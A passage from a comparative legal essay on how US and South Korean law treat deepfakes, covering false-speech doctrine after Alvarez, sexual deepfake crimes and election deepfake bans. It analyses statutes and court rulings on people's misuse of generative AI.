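- **Messengers.** It applied to anyone who spread the statement, including a billboard company.
- **Fit.** It harmed some campaigns that had obeyed the law, and failed to punish in time those that had broken it.

Several of these faults are procedural. A legislature could let only a public prosecutor bring complaints, exempt billboard companies and cover only material lies. But the Eighth Circuit held that even a well-drafted law fails if correcting the false statement would work as well, and the state bears the burden of proof. South Korea's Constitutional Court, by contrast, upheld part of a comparable election law, Article 250(2), and raised the concern about floods of complaints only against the slander provision.

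Deepfake laws invite the same tactics. In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government altered photographs of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, three candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law, and the Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation. The commissioner later said he would dismiss the complaints, but a federal judge held that this did not end the committee's lawsuit. On 16 September 2026, the judge barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. The ruling let them keep using AI-generated advertisements in that year's election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*).

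### What the law still punishes

The Supreme Court left in place older laws against specific kinds of lies. Breyer reviewed these laws to show how they differed from the Stolen Valor Act, and most have limits that the Act lacked.

| Wrong | Harm | State of mind | Link between lie and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The victim's actual loss | Intent to deceive | The victim relied on a material lie |
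| Defamation of a public official | Damage to reputation | Knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth | The statement is of a kind that harms reputation |
| Perjury | A threat to the integrity of court judgments | Deliberate falsehood under oath | The lie is material to the case |
| Lying to federal officials | Interference with a department's work | Knowing and wilful falsehood | The lie is material |
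| Impersonating a federal officer | Damage to the government's work and good name | Deliberate pretence | The pretence may need to have changed what someone did |
| Hoaxes about attacks or disasters | Substantial public harm | Knowing falsehood | The harm is foreseeable or very likely |

True threats are also unprotected, mainly because they make people fear violence rather than because they are false. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must prove that the speaker was at least reckless about causing that fear. A synthetic video of a named person being beaten could be a true threat.

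A specific harm, a culpable state of mind and a causal link recur throughout this list, and a deepfake law that requires all three is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. But the pattern has exceptions, which Alito cited against the majority. A witness commits perjury even if nobody believes the lie, and lying to a federal official is a crime even if the government loses no money.

Many harmful deepfakes already fall under these laws. Using a cloned voice to persuade an accountant to transfer money is fraud, and a forged confession can be defamation. A fake video of a popular singer endorsing a candidate is harder to fit under them. It may win votes, but it does not obviously damage the singer's reputation, and the voters who believe it lose no money. Legislators keep trying to write new laws because of cases like this.

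Lies about how to vote are a special case. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but it fits the reasoning in *Alvarez*. The date of an election is easy to check and not a matter of political opinion, and a voter who believes a lie about it can lose the chance to vote.

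The main federal prosecution of this kind failed for lack of evidence, not on First Amendment grounds. Just before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted or reposted three images on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors used a law descended from the Enforcement Act of 1870, which makes it a crime to conspire to injure people in the exercise of their rights. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. A Lawfare article published before the appeal was decided described the case as a test of whether the First Amendment allows such prosecutions at all. The Second Circuit did not answer that question in *United States v. Mackey* (2025). It ordered an acquittal because prosecutors had not proved that Mackey agreed with anyone else to deceive voters. The law therefore does not cover a person who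 posts such an image alone, even with intent to deceive.

### Counter-speech against realistic video

Kennedy's trust in counter-speech suited the facts of *Alvarez* very well. The lie was simple to check, everyone knew who had told it, and there was no deadline for correcting it. A fake video of a candidate may come from an anonymous account two days before a vote. The candidate will deny it, but guilty candidates also issue denials, and voters cannot consult a register to confirm that a person never said something.

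Supporters of counter-speech often cite a doctored 2019 video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, appear drunk. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a student law review note, describes how a newspaper publishers' group argued against California's first election deepfake bill by pointing out that The Washington Post and others had quickly debunked the video. The example shows how fast a correction can appear, but not how many of the people who saw the video also saw the correction, or whether they believed it.

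In the Mackey case, about 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the number in the images. The company that controlled the number set up an automatic reply explaining that the advertisement had nothing to do with the Clinton campaign, and about 98 percent of those people received it. Prosecutors produced no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting. The correction reached people only because acting on the lie meant texting a number that somebody else controlled. People who believe a fake video don't contact anyone, so there is no comparable way to find them.

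Minnesota had argued that corrections come too late at the end of a campaign. The Eighth Circuit replied that the state's own procedure was no faster, so if counter-speech came too late, the law would too. This is a good argument against a law enforced through hearings. It is weaker against a law whose heavy penalty deters people from posting fakes, though the state would need evidence of that effect.

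A court order to take the video down could also work quickly, but a judge would have to decide within days, and on little evidence, what was fake. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before a final ruling on it. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau (2026) examine such orders, along with compulsory disclaimers and exemptions for satire, in the election deepfake laws of 20 states. They conclude that *Alvarez* strongly protects false political speech.

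The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron identified a further difficulty in 2019, which they called the liar's dividend. As more people learn that video can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as a deepfake. Publicity about fakes therefore does a kind of harm that Kennedy did not have to consider, since exposing Alvarez did not make anyone doubt the real holders of the medal. Alito did raise a similar concern, warning that a stream of stories about impostors would make the public sceptical of the awards. Criminal trials would also publicise fakes, so the liar's dividend weakens the case for counter-speech more than it strengthens the case for prosecution.

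Counter-speech is a fairly reliable remedy for claims that people can check, but it may not work against realistic video released late in a campaign. States must prove that counter-speech would fail, so this uncertainty mostly benefits the speaker.

### Lie or forgery

Some reformers accept *Alvarez* but argue that a deepfake is not the kind of lie it protects. Green's *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* distinguishes ordinary falsehoods about a candidate from fabricated recordings of the candidate saying things they never said. If I tell you that the mayor took a bribe, you can ask how I know and whether I have a grudge, but after watching a video of it, you may feel that you saw it yourself and stop asking about me.

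This also weakens the objection that the state should not decide what is true. It is much easier to decide whether the mayor said the words in a recording than whether a health law funds abortion. Partial changes and jokes are harder to judge. The Montana flyers used real photographs with added symbols, which voters might take as evidence or as a crude comment on the candidates' politics.

Existing categories of unprotected false speech offer only limited support for a ban on deepfakes in political advertisements. Loewenstein (2024), which examines whether Congress could enact such a ban, lists impersonation of government officials among these categories, alongside defamation and fraud. But many candidates hold no office, and Kennedy explained laws against impersonating officials as protecting the government's own processes. Trademark law may be a closer fit. Breyer thought it the nearest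 comparison to the Stolen Valor Act because a counterfeit brand misleads people about where something comes from, and he noted that a court had applied trademark law to a political organisation using another's name. A fake endorsement similarly misleads voters about its source.

Other reformers want to change the test. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that the fear of letting officials decide what is true justifies protecting many lies, but argues that governments should have more room to act against doctored videos and other falsehoods that cause serious harm. Chesney and Citron oppose a flat ban on deepfakes because people alter video for many harmless reasons, and favour narrower liability for harmful ones. *Destined to Deceive*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, proposes punishing political deepfakes that cause foreseeable harm. Courts would consider all the circumstances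 instead of a fixed list of elements. The note cites *Alvarez* and ordinary tort law in support. This flexibility would help courts catch unusual cases, but people deciding whether to post a parody would have little idea how a court might rule.

Defenders of the present rule see deepfakes as a new form of an old practice. FIRE, a free-speech group, recalls that Newsweek warned about the "scary" consequences of digitally altered photographs in 1990, the year Adobe released Photoshop. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because generative AI can produce realistic video with much less skill and time than convincing Photoshop work required. Techdirt's *The First Amendment Gives You The Right To Lie, Even With AI* draws on the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff's book *Liar in a Crowded Theater* to argue that speakers may lie unless they cause some other harm that the law recognises. The article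 reported no sign that anyone had enforced the election deepfake laws that California and Texas passed in 2019. This may be because few people were making harmful fakes, or because prosecutors doubted the laws would survive a court challenge.

Eugene Volokh has defended free speech in many cases, but in *Alvarez* he signed a brief that supported the government's view of false statements. A scholar in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* expects most of the justices to follow the appeals courts and prefer counter-speech, but declines to make a firm prediction.

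A state seeking a new category of unprotected speech would need to show that Americans have long punished that kind of speech. Forgery has such a history, but forgery law traditionally applied mainly to documents with legal force, such as deeds and cheques, and required an intent to defraud. A fake campaign video has no legal force, and its maker usually wants votes rather than money.

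## Sexual deepfakes: two criminal laws compared

Legislators in both countries have agreed much more easily about sexual deepfakes than about political ones. Nobody in South Korea's National Assembly voted against the September 2024 amendment to the Sexual Crimes Act, and only two members of the US House of Representatives opposed the Take It Down Act in April 2025. Both laws protect real people from being depicted in sexual material without their consent. South Korea's law makes it a crime to create, keep or watch such material, while the US federal crime begins at publication.

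### Article 14-2 before and after the amendment

South Korea created a specific offence for sexual deepfakes in 2020. Until then, according to Cho's *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites*, prosecutors could use only defamation and obscenity law against people who made them, and neither was designed for the purpose.

To convict someone of making a sexual deepfake under Article 14-2, prosecutors must prove that the defendant edited, combined or processed a photograph, video or sound recording of a person's face, body or voice. They must also prove that the defendant did this against the person's will and that the result could arouse sexual desire or shame. The result need not look real, and the victim need not prove harm. The wording is not limited to nudity, so a classmate's face on a body in transparent underwear could qualify.

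Before the amendment, prosecutors also had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the material. Someone caught with fake nudes could say they were for private use, and the charge might fail without messages or posts showing a plan to share them. The amendment removed the intent requirement. A separate paragraph punishes distribution, including of copies and copies of copies. It also applies when the person in the picture agreed to the editing but not to the sharing.

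Baek and Park set the old and new texts side by side. The main changes, which took effect on 16 October 2024, were these:

| Act | Old penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, with intent to distribute | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the intent |
| Distributing | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
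| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | None under this article | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |
| Using the material to threaten someone | Ordinary law on threats | At least 1 year |

The rules on profit and blackmail changed most. The old rule on profit had no minimum sentence, according to Daum News' *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn*. Judges can increase the maximum penalty by up to half for people who habitually make or distribute sexual deepfakes. The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* reports that a companion amendment raises the minimum sentence for blackmailing a child or teenager to three years for threats and five for coercion.

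The amendment followed a wave of cases in schools and universities. Baek and Park cite Education Ministry figures showing that schools reported 617 victims, 588 of them students, between January and 6 September 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo told the Cabinet in October that many offenders were teenagers who did not realise that making such videos was a serious crime.

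### The missing word "knowingly"

The new crime of possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes caused a last-minute dispute. On 25 September 2024 the Legislation and Judiciary Committee added the word "knowingly". Some members feared police might otherwise investigate people who had stored or watched a deepfake without realising what it was, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). Others thought the word would clash with the terminology of existing law.

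The next day the opposition, which held a majority, proposed deleting the word, and the Assembly agreed. It then passed the bill 241 to 0, with eight abstentions. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* concluded that people could now be punished even if they did not know a video was a deepfake. But a Korea Herald article, carried as Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), reported the same evening that the safeguard was still in the bill.

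The Korea Herald was wrong about the text, but The Asia Business Daily probably overstated the effect of the deletion. Under Article 13 of the Criminal Act, people who are unaware of the facts that make up a crime are not punishable unless a statute provides otherwise, and Article 14-2 does not. The older provision on possessing illegally filmed sexual material also lacks the deleted word. Prosecutors should therefore still have to prove intent. Korean courts find intent when someone realised that a fact was likely and went ahead anyway, so a viewer who suspected that a video was a deepfake and kept watching could be guilty. The deleted word might have made intent harder to prove in such a case. Its absence also matters before trial, because an officer reading Article 14-2 alone sees no reason to ask what the viewer knew.

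### What the Take It Down Act punishes

In October 2023, someone used Instagram photographs of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old Texas student, to make fake nudes, which then spread on Snapchat. According to Baek and Park, the company did not remove them for nine months, and the case led directly to the Take It Down Act. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. The House passed it 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and CNN's Clare Duffy described it as the federal law that victims had spent months demanding. The Act also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, a duty separate from the crimes it defines.

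The Act covers genuine intimate images as well as digital forgeries. For a digital forgery of an adult, federal prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it through an online service;
- it shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act, and a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic image;
- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
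- what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

Both countries require consent to be voluntary, and both distinguish consent to an image's creation from consent to its publication. The rule about public or commercial settings comes from laws on genuine images and fits deepfakes less well. Someone who makes a deepfake of an actor who has appeared nude in a film could argue that the actor had already exposed what the fake shows, even though the actor never performed the scene.

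The Act does not define public concern. In other cases, the Supreme Court has used the phrase for speech about political, social or similar issues. A fake nude of a senator would not be a matter of public concern just because the senator is famous, but a defendant might argue that a fake scene commented on a real scandal. Article 14-2 has no exception for matters of public concern. A photomontage that mocks a president's vanity by showing the president naked could meet its definition, so the artist would have to rely on general defences in Korean criminal law. In the United States, the montage would probably fall outside the Act for two separate reasons: it is political, and nobody would take it for a photograph.

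When a forgery shows a minor, prosecutors need not prove lack of consent, actual harm or that the image is not a matter of public concern. They must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone's sexual desire. Publishing a forgery carries a maximum sentence of two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Threatening to publish one in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress carries up to 18 months for an adult victim and 30 months for a minor. South Korea's minimum sentence for blackmail with a deepfake of an adult is one year, while the maximum under this American provision is 18 months, although extortion law may add more. The American law exempts people who share an image in good faith to report a crime, treat a patient or help a victim.

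### State crimes and the right to sue

State laws filled some of the gap before 2025, and some still go further than the federal crime. Aikey (2026) calls them inconsistent and says they leave many survivors without a meaningful remedy. Virginia added deepfakes to its intimate-image law in 2019, but prosecutors there must prove an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. South Dakota's law on images of adults covers only distribution and sale. Texas went further in 2023 by making it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, with up to a year in jail. That law covered only videos, but in 2025 the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 449* extended it to still pictures by replacing "video" with "media", defined as any visual depiction.

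California relies more on civil suits. Its 2019 law lets victims claim statutory damages without proving how much harm the image caused. Baek and Park report that, since an amendment in October 2025, these damages range from $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted maliciously. Statutory damages matter because victims can rarely put a dollar amount on humiliation or show which employer turned them down after seeing the image.

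The DEFIANCE Act would create a similar right in federal court. It would let victims sue people who knowingly made a sexual deepfake, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Defendants would be liable if they knew the victim had not consented or recklessly ignored that possibility, and labeling the image as fake would not protect them. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could use a pseudonym, and would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

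The bill has support from both parties. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026) names a Democrat and a Republican as leaders of the campaign in the House. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but by early December the House had not voted on it. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote.

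### Why intimate-image laws survive *Alvarez*

American courts have mostly treated intimate images as a matter of privacy rather than falsity, and three state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing genuine ones. The same approach may help a law against fake images survive *United States v. Alvarez*, which limited the government's power to punish false statements.

In *People v. Austin* (2019), Bethany Austin found nude photographs that a neighbour had sent of herself to Austin's fiancé. The engagement ended, and he told relatives that Austin was crazy and no longer cooked or did chores. Austin sent them a letter giving her side of the story and enclosed the neighbour's pictures. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent, even though the law required no intent to harm. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning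 that the law regulated a private matter and depended on how someone obtained an image and whether the person in it consented, not on what the image conveyed. Two dissenters thought the law was plainly content-based, because it applied to sexual images, and that it failed strict scrutiny. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The other two courts applied strict scrutiny and still upheld their states' laws. In Vermont's *State v. VanBuren* (2018), the defendant had got into a man's Facebook account and posted nude photographs that another woman had sent him. Vermont's highest court found that the state had a compelling interest in preventing such exposure and that the law was narrowly drawn. It later ended the prosecution, however, because the state had not shown that the woman could reasonably expect the man to keep the pictures private. In Minnesota's *State v. Casillas* (2020),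 the defendant had used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain intimate images, sent them to 44 people and posted them online. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the law, whereas the Eighth Circuit had struck down Minnesota's law against political falsehoods in 2014.

Part of the difference is that an intimate image directly injures the person in it, while Xavier Alvarez's lie injured no particular person. Counter-speech also clearly fails, since nothing a victim could write would make viewers forget the picture. And a court in a privacy case has to decide only whether the image is intimate and whether the person agreed to share it, not what is true about politics or history.

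This reasoning only partly covers deepfakes. In all three cases the pictures were real, so publishing them revealed something the victims had kept private. A fake nude reveals nothing about the victim's body, because the body shown is someone else's or computer-generated. Congress dealt with this by making lack of consent the test for forgeries, in place of the reasonable expectation of privacy it required for genuine images. A defendant could therefore argue that the privacy cases do not apply and that the forgery is simply a false statement, which *Alvarez* protects.

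The better answer is that the Act requires not only falsity but also an identifiable victim and either harm or intent to harm, which are the limits Justice Breyer recommended in *Alvarez*. American law has also long let people sue those who use their likeness without permission or portray them in a false and offensive way. The requirement that a forgery look authentic helps the government too, since it excludes cartoons and obvious satire. But it also excludes crude fakes, which can still injure their victims when passed around a school.

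### Making, posting and watching

Suppose a university student uses an app to turn a classmate's Instagram photograph into a realistic nude. Both are adults, and the student shows the image to nobody.

If a student makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate but doesn't publish it, the student has committed a crime in South Korea punishable by up to seven years in prison. In the United States, federal criminal law does not apply because the student has published nothing. Texas could prosecute the student for making the deepfake, and the classmate could sue under the DEFIANCE Act, but in many states the student has done nothing illegal.

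Defenders of the Korean rule can argue that the classmate loses control of the image as soon as the file exists, because phones get stolen and friendships end. The earlier requirement to prove intent also protected makers who planned to share an image but had not yet left evidence of that plan. Critics can reply that a picture nobody else sees is close to a private fantasy, and that police can usually find it only by searching someone's devices. The same picture drawn from imagination would break no law in either country. The Korean rule is easiest to defend as prevention, but prevention alone makes it hard to justify a maximum sentence equal to that for posting the picture to thousands of people.

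American constitutional law would make it difficult to copy the Korean ban on possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may not punish people for possessing obscene material in their own homes. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it made an exception for sexual images of real children, because the state was protecting the victims and trying to destroy the market. *Osborne* relied on the abuse of children in making the pictures, and making a deepfake of a real adult does not involve that kind of abuse, though a legislator could argue that the person depicted is a victim too.

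If the student posts the picture, it is a crime in both countries, but American prosecutors have more to prove. The two definitions also leave out different things. Article 14-2 covers sexualised voice recordings and crude composites, which the Take It Down Act does not. Baek and Park warn that Article 14-2 does not reach synthetic images made without an original. Someone could describe the classmate to an image generator, or use a model that can already generate a celebrity's face, without editing a photograph. The American definition covers such images, because it includes forgeries made by any technological means as long as the person is identifiable. Baek and Park also find that the Korean article does not apply when someone posts an ordinary photograph of the victim beside a stranger's sex video, so that viewers assume they show the same person. Nobody has edited the victim's image,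 but the damage can be worse than that of a composite.

Suppose the student posts the picture in a chat room and thirty people look at it. In South Korea, each viewer could face up to three years in prison if prosecutors can prove intent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act does not make viewing the picture a crime. Viewers could be sued under the DEFIANCE Act if they asked for the picture and received it, but not if they only scrolled past it.

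There is a good argument for treating viewers who order pictures of named women and rate them as participants. The group exists because of them, and the victim may find their attention as painful as the making of the file. The argument is much weaker for someone whom a friend added to the group an hour earlier. Article 14-2 sets the same maximum penalty for both kinds of viewer and leaves prosecutors and judges to distinguish between them.

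The results change if the classmate is under 18. South Korea has a separate statute on sexual exploitation material involving children and adolescents, with much heavier penalties. In the United States, federal law on child sexual abuse material covers images altered to make an identifiable child appear to engage in sexual conduct, and it punishes possession and deliberate viewing. But an image that shows only nudity may not meet the law's definition of sexual conduct. According to Baek and Park, more than 20 states have made possession of sexual deepfakes of children a serious crime, and a few also punish viewing. In Florida, simple possession or viewing carries up to five years in prison, and the law presumes that anyone with three or more copies intends to distribute them.

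### A person who does not exist

In the fourth case, someone posts a realistic nude of an adult whom the software invented. No real person is harmed, and neither law applies. Article 14-2 requires that the defendant edited a real person's image against that person's will, and the Take It Down Act requires an identifiable individual.

A district court in Goyang, near Seoul, acquitted a man charged with sharing AI-generated pictures of nude women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer argued that the women were virtual. According to Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, the court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish whether there were any real victims, but it did not find that the women were invented. A defendant who used real photographs could benefit from the same doubt if the police cannot identify the people in them.

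Huh Young, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Party, and nine colleagues have proposed a bill to close this gap. It would punish people who use AI or similar technology to make sexually explicit material showing a fictional person whom viewers could mistake for a real one. Jung reports that the penalties would match those in Article 14-2, with up to seven years in prison for making or distributing the material and up to three for possessing or watching it. In August 2026 the bill went to a subcommittee of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee for detailed review.

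The bill would solve the problem of proof, but it would change what the crime protects. The dignity argument for Article 14-2 depends on there being a real person whose dignity is at stake. The sponsors refer instead to material that causes "sexual humiliation or disgust", which is closer to the reasoning behind obscenity law. South Korea already bans distributing obscene material online, so the bill would mainly add punishment for making, keeping and watching it, with the same penalties as when there is a real victim. The Constitutional Court would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, such as a lower penalty or a rule limited to people who pass the images off as real.

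South Korea's child protection statute covers sexual depictions of fictional children, including drawings, if viewers would clearly recognise the characters as minors. The Constitutional Court upheld that rule in 2015. In 1996, the US Congress banned computer-generated sexual images that appeared to show minors, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court held that sexual images of real children are unprotected because making them involves abuse. Images made without a child do not involve such abuse, so the government may ban them only if they are obscene. To be obscene, material must appeal to a sexual interest by community standards, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious value.

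In 2003, Congress replaced the ban with a law that is limited mainly to obscene depictions and applies even if the child depicted does not exist. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit considered how far the law reaches. According to the opinion, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), Anderegg, a software engineer, allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and transferring them to a minor. They conceded that the images in the charges showed no actual child.

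The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, because *Stanley* protects obscene material in the home and the exception in *Osborne* covers real children. The other charges remain. The government had offered four reasons to extend the exception, and the judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002:

- **Grooming.** Abusers might show the images to children, but the government may not ban material because someone could misuse it later.
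- **Encouragement.** The images might make abuse seem normal, but the government needed to show a much more direct link. The judges' own look at the research found inconclusive results.
- **The market.** Banning virtual images might reduce demand for real ones. The Supreme Court had found this implausible, reasoning that producers would not risk prosecution for abusing children if synthetic pictures would sell as well.
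- **Proof.** Investigators can no longer easily tell synthetic images from real ones, but the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech.

The argument about proof has held up best. In 2002 it was partly a prediction, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote then that the answer might change if technology made real abuse impossible to prosecute. In Anderegg's case, two of the three judges wrote separately that this may have happened and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They cited evidence that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse as computer-generated, and that investigators spend time looking for children who do not exist.

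The exception for possession at home is narrow, however. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children. It held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. So a person may be free to keep such an image at home but still commit a crime by downloading it. Anderegg allegedly made his own images, as anyone now can with generative AI, but he still faces the production charge.

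American law also treats deepfakes of real children differently. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered pictures of real children "implicate the interests of real children", and it left the ban on them in place because nobody had challenged it. Article 14-2 rests on the same idea, that the law protects the real person whose face is used. The Korean bill would remove the requirement that a real person be depicted when the image shows an adult. An American legislature could not go as far, because most realistic nudes of invented adults are not obscene, and *Stanley* would protect people who kept even the obscene ones at home.

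## Election deepfakes: a national ban and contested state bans

Election deepfake laws mainly protect voters, who can be misled even by a video that the candidate in it approved, whereas laws on sexual deepfakes protect people who never agreed to appear in them. For the 90 days before a vote, South Korea bans all campaigning with realistic AI-made media, regardless of who appears in it or what it shows. American states have passed narrower laws, but federal judges have stopped California and Hawaii from enforcing theirs, at least against the people who sued.

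### From labels to a ban

South Korea first tried to regulate election deepfakes with labels. Before the 2022 presidential election, the National Election Commission announced that campaigns could use deepfakes if they labeled them and avoided false claims and defamation, 한국법률일보 reported. The commission was responding to new uses of the technology such as "AI Yoon Suk-yeol", a synthetic double of the conservative candidate, who won the election.

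In late 2023 legislators considered a stricter rule. The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* reports that they disagreed sharply at first about how much of the technology to restrict, but that the subcommittee then agreed unanimously on a complete ban in the last 90 days before an election and compulsory labels before that. The newspaper's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* reports that the National Assembly passed the bill on 20 December. Its *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th* quotes a warning from Jo Won-yong, a professor at the commission's training institute, that abuse of deepfakes in an election could shake the foundation of a democratic republic. The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, 72 days before that year's general election.

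The first paragraph of Article 82-8 of the Election Act contains the 90-day ban. The second allows the same material at other times if it is clearly labeled as virtual and made with AI. An election commission can impose an administrative fine of up to 10 million won, without a trial, for leaving out the label.

Breaking the 90-day ban is a crime, and the minimum fine is 10 million won. People fined 1 million won or more for an election crime generally lose the right to vote for five years, and winning candidates lose their office. Even if a judge halved the minimum fine for mitigating reasons, it would still be five times that threshold.

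The 90-day ban can also cover a whole campaign. When the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon on 4 April 2025, the country had to elect a successor within 60 days, so candidates could not use labelled deepfakes at any point in the campaign. *Deepfakes, real votes* reported that the ban was still in force before the local elections of June 2026.

### Labelled, consented and true material

A label is no defence during the 90 days. Both the interior minister's statement and the text of Article 82-8 support this reading. Labelled material still counts as a deepfake under the article's second paragraph, and the first paragraph has no exception for labels.

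The ban also applies to deepfakes made with consent. In April 2025 the election commission gave two examples of posts that would be illegal, according to 한국법률일보. In one, a supporter makes a synthetic voice recording or image of a favoured candidate and posts it with a recommendation. In the other, an opponent makes a deepfake to draw attention to an issue about a candidate and adds that the candidate should lose. The commission cited the popularity of AI profile pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, as a sign of how easily anyone could now break the law.

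The ban also covers true content. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) gives the example of a reconstruction of a proven event that has no surviving footage. Other examples are a video that only improves the weather behind a candidate, and a virtual persona that lets someone from a vulnerable minority campaign without revealing their identity.

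The ban has two limits. First, the material must be hard to distinguish from reality. This should exclude an obvious cartoon but little else, because under the commission's guidance any possibility of misunderstanding is enough. Second, the person must be campaigning, which under Article 58 of the Election Act does not include simply expressing an opinion about an election. Both of the commission's examples combine a deepfake with a message about who should win or lose. A clip that only mocks a candidate might therefore be lawful, but its maker would be relying on a distinction between opinion and campaigning that officials and judges may draw differently.

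Defenders can argue that a ban on a technique is easier to apply than a ban on lies, because election officials do not have to decide within days whether a claim about a candidate is true, or whether a video helps or hurts the candidate. The rule also treats every party alike. These advantages matter in an election, when an official's wrong decision can affect the result.

Open Net replies that existing law was enough for harmful deepfakes, since the commission had already said that those presenting false facts could be punished. It also cites the Constitutional Court's statement, in decisions of 2022 and 2023, that freedom should be the rule for political expression and prohibition the exception. The 2023 compromise supports Open Net's argument. A label that gives voters enough information 91 days before an election should still give them some at 89 days. The shorter time to correct misleading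 clips near the vote is a weak reason to ban a clip that is labelled, accurate and made with the candidate's consent.

### The older crime of publishing false facts

Article 250 punishes false statements about candidates in any medium. Prosecutors must prove that the statement was false, that the defendant knew or at least accepted that it might be false, and that the purpose was to get a candidate elected or defeated. The 90-day ban includes only the last of these elements, the electoral purpose. The *Public Official Election Act* also has an older rule against spreading falsehoods online about candidates and their close relatives.

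If someone falsely claims in a text post that a candidate accepted a bribe, only Article 250 applies. A realistic AI video of the candidate confessing to the same invented bribe can violate both Article 250 and Article 82-8. If the candidate really took the bribe and a voter uses AI to re-enact the scene in the last 90 days before the election, Article 250 does not apply, but Article 82-8 can.

In 2023, the Assembly connected the two laws by adding a paragraph to Article 250 that covers false statements in unlabelled deepfakes outside the 90-day period.

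| Rule | Period | What is unlawful | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 82-8(1) | Last 90 days | Campaigning with realistic AI-made media | Up to 7 years, or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won |
| Article 82-8(2) | Before the last 90 days | The same without a label | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won |
| Article 250(1) | Any time | A false statement that favours a candidate | Up to 5 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won |
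| Article 250(2) | Any time | A false statement that damages a candidate | Up to 7 years, or a fine of 5 million to 30 million won |
| Article 250(4) | Before the last 90 days | Either kind of false statement in an unlabelled deepfake | Up to 5 or 7 years, or a fine of up to 50 million won |

The dates of the first known cases show which rules officials used. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) says that a local election commission in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each. The fines came in December 2025, more than five months before the local elections and therefore before the 90-day ban began. Because a commission cannot convict anyone, they were almost certainly for missing labels. The complaint against Park Seong-jin, the would-be mayor in the AI news anchor case, came 114 days before the vote. This was also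 before the ban began, so the complaint must have concerned labels or falsehood.

### The Harris parody

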